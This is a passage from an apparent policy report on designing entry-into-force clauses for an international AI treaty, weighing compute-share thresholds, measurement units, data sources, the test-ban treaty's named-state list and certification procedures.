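The same effect appears in real data. Pilz and colleagues put the American systems in their dataset at 9.1 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations a second, or 850,000 H100-equivalents, and the Chinese ones at 1.9 × 10²⁰, or 110,000. China therefore has 21 per cent as much compute as the United States in 16-bit operations, but 13 per cent as much in H100-equivalents. If the other countries' systems convert at about the European rate, switching from 16-bit operations to H100-equivalents lowers China's share of the whole dataset from about 15 per cent to about 10.

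Outsiders can check electrical power use. Scher and colleagues point out that large data centres need visible transmission lines and give off heat that satellites can detect. But weighting states by power would favour those with inefficient chips. Computation per watt in the leading systems improved by about 1.34 times a year, so a state that replaced its old chips with better ones could double its compute without gaining any weight. A meter at the gate would also count the electricity used for cooling and ordinary servers.

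Rated speed leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running trained models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A unit based on agent capacity would give more weight to states with the newest hardware, but it would rely on tests and modelling that governments could dispute. Operations multiplied by number length is probably the better choice for a treaty, because anyone can calculate it from the manufacturer's specifications.

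The clause would also need a minimum size for the clusters it counts, as IMO's tonnage figures have for ships. The MIRI draft covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues include a system only if it had at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance when it began operating. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, which put the minimum at roughly 2,000. A moving minimum suits research on the largest systems, but in a treaty it would rise for smaller states every time an American company built a larger leading system.

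### One cluster, three states

A data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from another and serve a customer from a third. In the earlier five-state example, Ardenia holds 40 units, Belmark 25, Corvia 15, Dunmore 12 and Estoria 8, and the threshold is 60 per cent. Suppose five of Estoria's units are a single cluster that an Ardenian company owns and rents to an AI developer from Belmark. The table gives the result for two groups of ratifying states.

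| Rule | State credited with the cluster | Everyone except Ardenia ratifies | Ardenia, Corvia and Estoria ratify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cluster stands | Estoria | 60%, met | 63%, met |
| Who owns it | Ardenia | 55%, not met | 63%, met |
| Who rents it | Belmark | 60%, met | 58%, not met |

Several states can have legal power over the same cluster. Estoria can send inspectors and cut off the electricity, Ardenia can give orders to the owner, and Belmark can forbid its developer to train a model there. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so their authority extends to many data centers abroad. Drafters who used legal command as the test would have to rank these powers, and each government would presumably rank its own highest.

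In *人工智能计算主权*, a study of "compute sovereignty", Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, separate three possible meanings of control: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. They examine nine cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the public cloud market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres). Of these, 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had infrastructure for training models.

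Counting public cloud compute by territory would give most states no weight at all. Counting by chip supplier would concentrate the weight even more. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers five designers that together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are American and Huawei is Chinese, so a threshold based on suppliers would depend almost entirely on two governments.

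Measuring compute by chip ownership would also miss many of the companies whose work an AI treaty is likely to restrict. Epoch AI notes that most developers of the most advanced models do not own the chips they use. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and it rents most of them from other companies.

Assigning compute to the state where the data centre stands seems the best rule for a treaty that limits training and relies on inspections, because that state can let inspectors in and close the building. The International Court of Justice chose ship registration over ownership partly for a similar reason. Data centres are also harder to move than ship registrations, which can change within days, because a company must find land, power and cooling in the new country. The rule's weakness is that a developer can rent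 capacity abroad almost at once, so a state's weight under the treaty may be a poor measure of what its companies can do.

### What the public estimates cover

Pilz and colleagues estimate that in March 2025 about 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance was located in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. Their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, with about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's. They warn that adding a single system could change the distribution significantly. They think the national shares are broadly representative, because they checked them against other data.

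A newer estimate starts from customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts chips by owner. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates Chinese compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents,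 with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, against a world total of about 20 million.

| Estimate | United States | China | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10–20% of world capacity |
| Epoch AI, by destination, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | In principle, all chips in trade plus China's own production |
| Epoch AI, by owner, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | Five designers' chips, without smuggled ones |
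| ChinaTalk, by access | Not estimated | About 14% (9–24%) | China's supply, including smuggled and rented compute |

China's central estimate therefore ranges from 5 to 15 per cent, depending on the question. The largest known source of error is smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, entered China in breach of American export controls up to the end of 2025. That is 1.5 to 8 per cent of a world total of 20 million.

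Customs records also disagree. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch's data on individual clusters as lower bounds because the data include only systems Epoch could verify.

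A depositary could take a more cautious approach and ask what a source proves if nothing is known about the compute it misses. If a source covers a fraction $c$ of world compute and the ratifying states hold a share $s$ of that part, their true share $S$ must satisfy

$$cs \;\leq\; S \;\leq\; cs + (1 - c)$$

The 2025 dataset covers 15 per cent of the world's compute and places 75 per cent of that in the United States, so the American share of the world total could be anything from 11 to 96 per cent. To prove that a state with 75 per cent of the observed compute exceeds a threshold of 55 per cent, a source would have to cover more than 55/75, or about 73 per cent, of the world total. Nobody seriously thinks that the American share is as low as 11 per cent, but a government contesting a close result would start with the uncounted compute.

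### A reference date when the stock doubles within a year

A fixed table of compute would go out of date faster than any table in the climate treaties. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, it would have more than doubled in the ten months the Paris Agreement took to meet its conditions. In the seven years Kyoto took, it would have grown nearly 600 times, leaving the table covering less than 0.2 per cent of the total.

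Shares of world compute shift when states' compute grows at different rates, and there is no reason to expect equal growth. Suppose a state has 10 per cent of the world's compute, and its compute grows 3.3-fold a year while everyone else's grows 2.5-fold. Its share would be 12.8 per cent after one year and about 20 per cent after three. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, China's share rose from about 20 per cent in 2019 to about 40 per cent in early 2022, then fell to 15 per cent by March 2025, although they are unsure whether the peak was real.

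The data would have to be very recent. If the stock of chips grew 2.5 times a year, figures eleven months old, as IMO's can be, would miss more than half of it. Correct totals for dates only a few months apart can also look inconsistent. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of over 15 million in January, and by April Epoch's figures implied about 20 million for the end of 2025. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and one quarter at that rate turns 15 million into 20 million.

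The clause would also have to say when a chip starts to count. Epoch's sales data record deliveries, and companies may need months to install the chips and bring them online. If chips counted on delivery, a state that received many but lacked the electricity to run them would gain weight despite having little usable compute. Counting chips once they are installed would fit the purpose of a treaty better, but customs officers cannot see installation, so that date would be harder to verify. Because the figures would go out of date quickly, using current data from a single announced day seems preferable to freezing the figures at adoption, provided that the figures for that day are ready soon afterwards.

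### Draft treaties without a compute weight

On all these estimates, any threshold above about 29 per cent can be met only if the United States ratifies. A Kyoto-style threshold of 55 per cent would therefore require US ratification, which would also be enough on its own to meet the share condition. China's ratification would be necessary only at a much higher threshold, above 90 per cent if it has 10 per cent of world compute and above 95 if it has 5. At 92 per cent, China could block the treaty if the drafters counted chips by location but not if they counted them by owner. The other countries would also have to supply ten of their eighteen percentage points, so a handful of them could block it too. If the aim is to bring in both governments, naming them in the treaty is simpler and needs no data.

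No published draft AI treaty appears to set its entry into force by a share of compute. The 2025 MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles, none of them devoted to entry into force. Article XIV calls for a review conference "Three years after the entry into force of this Agreement", but the draft does not seem to specify what brings that about. It makes the United States and China the initial members of the council that would govern the agreement, but this is not a condition for entry into force. If governments adopted the text without adding a clause, the Vienna Convention's default would apply and every negotiating state would have to consent, so a state with no AI chips could hold up the treaty as easily as the United States.

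*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), co-written by Andrea Miotti, takes some of its principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither treaty weighted ratifications. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states, and the Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which governments have concluded, also uses a count. According to the American Society of International Law, it requires five ratifications, including three by members of the Council. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms as perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI, but a treaty between two states needs only the consent of both.

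The MIRI drafts would eventually produce much better data than any outside estimate. Under the companion version, each party must find and list all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days after the treaty enters into force. A compute threshold would need that list before then, when no government would yet have to compile it. For the earlier period, Scher and colleagues suggest that states rely on their intelligence services and voluntary exchanges of information. A depositary could hardly publish a table based on such information, though it may be enough for two governments deciding whether to trust each other.

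## Choosing a certification procedure for a compute threshold

Governments that still wanted a compute threshold would have to decide how to show that it had been met. Existing treaties offer four designs. Kyoto and Paris used a fixed table of emissions, and IMO's tonnage conventions use data updated at intervals. The HNS protocol relies on figures that governments file with their ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses a list of states that must all ratify, rather than a percentage.

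### The same two ratifications under each design

Suppose states A to E hold 50, 25, 10, 8 and 7 units of compute, 100 in all, and a treaty needs 55 per cent. A and D ratify, with 58 per cent between them. A year later the five states hold 80, 75, 12, 9 and 8 units, so A and D have

$$\frac{80 + 9}{184} \approx 48.4\%$$

Both ratifiers have increased their holdings, A by more than half, but B did not ratify and has tripled its own. The table below shows how each design treats the two ratifications if they arrive at adoption or a year later. If the design uses filed figures, the threshold has to be a quantity, here 55 units, because only ratifying states file and nobody has a world total. The named list consists of A and B, the two largest holders.

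| Design | A and D ratify at adoption | A and D ratify a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | 58%, met | 58%, met |
| Current data | 58%, met | 48.4%, not met |
| Filed figures, 55 units needed | 58 units, met | 89 units, met |
| Named list of A and B | B missing, not met | B missing, not met |

These results assume correct figures. The first-year entries for A and B could each be wrong by 10 per cent, in opposite directions. If A holds 55 units and B 22.5, A and D have 63 of 102.5 units, or 61.5 per cent. If A holds 45 and B 27.5, A and D have 53 of 97.5, or 54.4 per cent, and the threshold is not met. Opposite errors are quite likely with compute because a single mistake can cause both. If a cluster located in B is listed under A, A's entry is too high and B's is too low.

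The same errors in the later figures would leave A and D between 44.1 and 52.6 per cent, below the threshold in every case. In this example the choice of year matters more than the accuracy of the measurement.

### For and against a fixed table

The case for a fixed table has three premises:

1. The depositary must be able to show, on a particular day, that the threshold has been met.
2. With a published table this takes only addition, so nobody can dispute the result.
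3. Governments can plan together more easily if they know what each ratification will add.

Kyoto and Paris support all three, and even Niue's error in the Paris table caused no dispute.

The case against starts from the purpose of the threshold:

1. A weighted threshold should ensure that a treaty covers most of the resource when it begins to bind.
2. At recent growth rates, a table of compute would describe no more than 40 per cent of the stock after one year and 16 per cent after two.
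3. States' shares change along with the total.

The last premise is the weakest. A table from early 2025 would still show the United States as the only state that can block a 55 per cent threshold. It would be less reliable for China, whose estimated share has varied widely.

A fixed table therefore suits a treaty that governments expect to ratify within months, as they did with Paris, better than one that may wait seven years, as Kyoto did. Drafters who are unsure how long ratification will take could give the table an expiry date, after which new figures replace it. They could also use the table to choose a percentage that no likely group of ratifiers comes close to. In the example, A alone has 50 per cent, as do B, C, D and E together, and the next group up is A and E with 57. A threshold of 53 would be at least three points from each of these totals, while 55 would be only two points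 below the total for A and E.

### For and against current data

Using current data serves the threshold's purpose. In the example, it would have stopped the treaty from entering into force a year late, covering less than half the compute. But B may have been building data centres only for ordinary commercial reasons, and A, which accepted the treaty's limits, would have no treaty.

The small states also gain influence. With the fixed table, A needs only one other state, which can be any of them. With the later figures, A, C and D hold 101 of 184 units, or 54.9 per cent, so unless B joins, A needs all three small states, including E with its 8 units.

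The data must also be recent. If each state's compute grew at a steady rate through the year, the combined share of A and D fell below 55 per cent after a little more than four months. The tonnage figures that briefly put the ballast water convention over its threshold were about five months old.

Because compute is concentrated, all this is less serious for a threshold of 55 per cent than the example suggests. For the American share to fall from 72 per cent to 55, compute in the rest of the world would have to grow 2.1 times as much as American compute. If American compute tripled, compute in the rest of the world would have to grow more than sixfold. At a threshold of 75 or 90 per cent, ordinary growth could change the result within a quarter.

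*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a similar choice in deciding when an AI agreement should end. The condition for ending it should be unambiguous, but the conditions that best track the real risk are usually the hardest to verify, and the paper ranks accuracy above verifiability. For entry into force, verifiability should probably come first, because a treaty that starts with 53 per cent instead of 55 loses little, while a dispute over whether it has started could stop governments from applying it.

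### For and against figures filed by governments

The argument for using the figures governments file is that a government can find out what its own companies run, has no reason to misreport it, and doesn't need to know anyone else's total. The first claim is plausible for large clusters, but the other two are doubtful for compute.

If the resource grows quickly, a threshold set as a fixed quantity soon represents a much smaller share of the total. In the example, 55 units are 55 per cent of the total at adoption but only 30 per cent a year later, when B could meet the threshold alone with its 75 units. Drafters could schedule quarterly increases in the quantity, but they would have to guess the growth rate in advance.

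Misreporting is also more tempting when one state holds so much of the compute. State A could meet the threshold by itself if it reported 55 units instead of 50. That is an overstatement of 10 per cent, far less than Argentina would have needed to decide the Cape Town Agreement's result. A government might also leave military clusters off its report and so delay a treaty it supports.

Combining filed figures with outside estimates for the other states makes it possible to calculate a percentage again, but the result is biased if the estimates miss some compute. If A and D report all 58 of their units while the estimates catch only 80 per cent of the compute elsewhere, the published share is 58 of 91.6 units, or 63.3 per cent, when the true share is 58 per cent. Filed figures seem more useful for checking a table than for replacing one.

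### The test-ban treaty's 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, so the depositary only has to check the deposited ratifications against that list.

*A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report from the British disarmament institute Acronym, describes in detail the dispute that produced the list. Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that every state capable of testing (the five declared nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan) should join before the treaty took effect. India and Australia were among those who preferred a simple count of states. Britain suggested a formula that would identify the eight without naming them, and India, China and Israel objected to being singled out.

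In May 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, put forward a list of 37 states that would provide seismic stations or laboratories for the treaty's monitoring network. India withdrew its stations. To get around holdouts, Ramaker then proposed that 75 ratifications would be enough if the listed states had not all ratified after five years, unless a ratifying state asked for a conference to decide by a two-thirds majority. Russia and Britain rejected this.

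For the final text he turned to nuclear reactors. According to FAS's *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, an analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a state had to meet three tests to be listed:

- It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996.
- It appeared in one of two tables of countries with reactors, which the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in December 1995 and April 1996.
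- It had formally taken part in the Conference's 1996 session.

The Conference had admitted Israel and other new members on 17 June, so using the date of 18 June put Israel on the list. The participation test kept Yugoslavia off because governments disagreed about which state, if any, had inherited its seat. The analysis calls the reactors a reasonable but indirect link to the treaty's subject.

Acronym points out that India "could not simply withdraw" from the reactor list as it had from the monitoring stations. Drafters of an AI treaty could likewise base any list on a publication that already exists when they settle the text. India still complained that the condition infringed its sovereignty. Ramaker replied that every state remained free to decide whether to join, but India blocked the text in Geneva.

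By July 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing to run it. It is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* reports that the number rose from eight when Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The longer a treaty waits to enter into force, the more time states have to revoke their ratifications.

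The treaty has still had some effect. CTBTO counts ten occasions of testing since 1996, against more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and over 90 per cent of the planned 337 monitoring facilities are running. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. The United States has accused China of a very small test in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive and nobody can request an inspection to settle the matter (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). A compute treaty that relied on inspections would have the same gap until it entered into force.

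### Whether to name the states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's entry into force has been blocked more by the requirement that all 44 named states ratify than by the naming itself. The United States at one stage favoured requiring 40 ratifications, including those of the five nuclear powers. That condition would not have been met yet either, because three of the five have not ratified. Ramaker's fallback of 75 ratifications would have been met, since the treaty now has more than twice that number. The final text provides only for a conference on ways to speed up ratification, which some delegates called a "handwringing conference".

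The argument for a named list in an AI treaty is that a few states hold most of the compute, everyone knows which they are, and nobody can measure their shares well. All of this is true for now, but the argument weakens as other states build up compute, because a state that becomes important after adoption will not be on the list. Each named state also gets a veto. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a possible agreement between NATO's members and China, which Iceland could delay if the treaty named all of them as necessary.

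For a treaty meant to bind both the United States and China, the best design is probably to require ratification by those two states and a modest number of others, and to give a conference real power to waive the named-state requirement after a few years. This is an inference from the test-ban treaty's history, and no treaty has tried the combination. A threshold based on share of compute makes more sense if governments want the treaty to be able to start without China, or if they refuse to name any states. They should then use current data from announced dates and include clauses to deal with problems that have arisen under other treaties.

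### Which figures count

Scher and colleagues expect a real agreement to leave many details out of its text, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection rules to agreements between each state and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspection rules can be settled after a treaty enters into force, but the threshold for entry into force has to be applied before then, when states cannot yet use the amendment procedure. Its details therefore belong in the treaty or in a decision adopted with it.

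Eight clauses seem worth including. Treaties or their governing bodies have already used a reference date, a ban on double counting and a named certifier. The rule for missing data below applies to non-ratifying states a rule that already exists for ratifying states. The verification period, the safety margin, the time limit for challenges and the ban on reopening are inferences from depositary practice and from cases that went wrong. No weighted threshold has included all of them.

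The clause should name four test dates a year and count only figures for those days. Kyoto used figures for 1990 and the IMO uses figures for 31 December, but a year between test dates is too long for compute. At growth of 2.5 times a year, figures that are one quarter old already miss a fifth of the stock. With quarterly dates, a state that ratifies in January has to wait until the end of March to know whether its ratification has met the threshold. Governments might also try to arrange their holdings to suit the date. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, so nobody could plan and build one between two test dates. A government could still hurry or delay the opening of one that was nearly finished, and a clause on dates cannot prevent that.

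For missing data, the Kyoto and Paris tables left some states out of the total altogether. That does little harm if the states are small. If B were missing in the example, A and D would have 58 of 75 units, or 77.3 per cent. A safer rule would treat ratifiers and outsiders differently:

- A ratifying state that files no figure adds nothing to the ratifiers' sum, but an estimate of its compute stays in the total. The HNS protocol is stricter and refuses the instrument.
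- A state outside the treaty counts at the top of the range of published estimates. If the range for B were 20 to 30 units, A and D would have 58 of 105, or 55.2 per cent.

This makes the threshold harder to meet, especially if the data are poor. The main objection is that it rewards secrecy, since B can raise its own estimate by hiding chips. But any chips B hides are part of world production, which is easier to estimate than its distribution. The certifier could therefore cap B's figure at total production minus the chips located elsewhere.

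The ban on double counting can start from the sentence on regional organisations in the Kyoto and Paris clauses. It should also state that the European Union's instrument does not add the compute of members that have not ratified, a question Paris left open. A further sentence would have to credit each cluster only to the state where it stands. Enforcing this takes a register with a number for each cluster, like the numbers IMO requires ships to carry, and companies and armed forces would dislike disclosing where their clusters are.

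Operators could also avoid registration by splitting their clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, lists the sizes above which three of them would license or monitor hardware: 16 H100s, 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 100 H100s) and 10¹⁸ (about 1,000). If an operator split 1,100 H100s equally among ten sites, each site would fall below the highest limit but exceed the other two. The certifier can tolerate some splitting, because operators inside and outside the treaty can both do it, and the measured share changes only if one group does it more.

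### From the figures to an announcement

When the figures for a test date first reach the threshold, the certifier should have about 45 days to check them before anyone announces a result. IMO needed 52 days to publish a first result for the ballast water convention. If the treaty's waiting period runs from the test date and lasts 180 days, the check does not delay entry into force, but governments and companies have less time to prepare once the result is certain. Opponents could use the 45 days to press a ratifying state to withdraw its ratification, which UN practice normally allows until a treaty is in force. The treaty can prevent this by barring withdrawals between the test date and entry into force.

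A safety margin would deal with errors that the check does not find. Suppose the figures for ratifiers and for outsiders may each be wrong by a fraction $e$, in opposite directions. A published share $s$ guarantees a true share of at least $\theta$ if

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \;\geq\; \frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \cdot \frac{1+e}{1-e}$$

With a threshold of 55 per cent and errors of up to 10 per cent, the published share must be at least 59.9 per cent. A and C would pass with 60 per cent, but A and D would fail with 58. No weighted threshold appears to have had such a margin, although one could have helped when the ballast water convention's parties seemed to exceed its threshold by 0.03 percentage points.

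Requiring a margin above 55 per cent would delay some treaties whose ratifiers really held 55 per cent. Unlike a fixed threshold of 60 per cent, a margin tied to the published error shrinks as measurement improves. With errors of 3 per cent, a published share of 56.5 per cent is enough. Governments that fear delay more than a treaty entering into force too early should choose a smaller margin.

The treaty text must also say who certifies that the threshold is met. IMO's environment committee settled this for the Hong Kong Convention by leaving the final calculation to the Secretary-General. The UN's lawyers are unlikely to want to judge estimates of chip stocks, so a compute treaty would need a technical panel to calculate the share and a depositary to announce it. Governments would have to pay for the panel and agree on its members before the treaty existed.

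Finding neutral members for the panel would be difficult, and much of the evidence comes from a few companies and customs offices. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* also warns that states may see a council of experts with power over an agreement's end as a limit on their sovereignty. A panel that only calculates a percentage has much less discretion. Ratifying and non-ratifying states could each appoint half the panel, which could calculate the share from two independent sets of data and use the lower result.

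### Challenges and finality

The UN already limits the time for objecting to corrections of mistakes in a treaty's text. According to the United Nations summary of depositary practice, the Secretary-General circulates the proposed correction and normally allows 90 days for objections. He still circulates a later objection, but only as a "communication" without legal effect. For the Coffee Agreement of 1962 he allowed 30 days, because 90 would have run past the period for signature. Thirty days also seems right for compute, since governments will have known the panel's method in advance. The drawback is that a correct objection may arrive too late.

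The UN has never settled whether one government's objection can block a correction, because the Secretary-General has always persuaded the objector to withdraw. This weakness would matter more in an AI treaty, since a state determined to stop the treaty might not be persuaded. The text should therefore leave the decision to the panel and require it to rule only on objections that could change the result. If A, C and D had ratified with 68 per cent and E claimed 9 units instead of 7, their share would still be 66.7 per cent, so the panel could record the claim without investigating it.

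Since 1969 the UN has relied on experts in this way to correct its technical regulations for motor vehicles, which are full of figures and formulas. Once a specialist working party approves the corrections, the UN makes them without the 90-day procedure. All parties to the agreement behind those regulations sit in the working party, but a compute panel would be smaller. States that have not signed should therefore at least be able to challenge their own figures, although the UN gives their objections no effect when it corrects a text.

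After the time limit, the finding should be final even if better figures appear. The nearest precedents are the UN's rule that a withdrawal cannot undo conditions already met and the HNS clause, which depends on the information the Secretary-General has received. The drawback is that a treaty may be in force even though its ratifiers never held the required share.

A compute treaty could make its entry into force depend on the panel's finding instead of on the share of compute. A revised estimate could not then undo entry into force, though an invalid instrument still could. The strongest objection is that a depositary's mistake cannot bring a treaty into force, as the UN accepted in 1973 when it reversed its announcement on the Statelessness Protocol. But that reversal followed from the Protocol's own conditions, and a compute treaty could set different ones.

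A compute treaty would need this protection more than the shipping or climate treaties did. One of the MIRI drafts would require cluster lists soon after entry into force, and these would almost certainly differ from the panel's table. Without a ban on reopening the certification, a government that regretted joining could use those lists to argue that it had never been bound.
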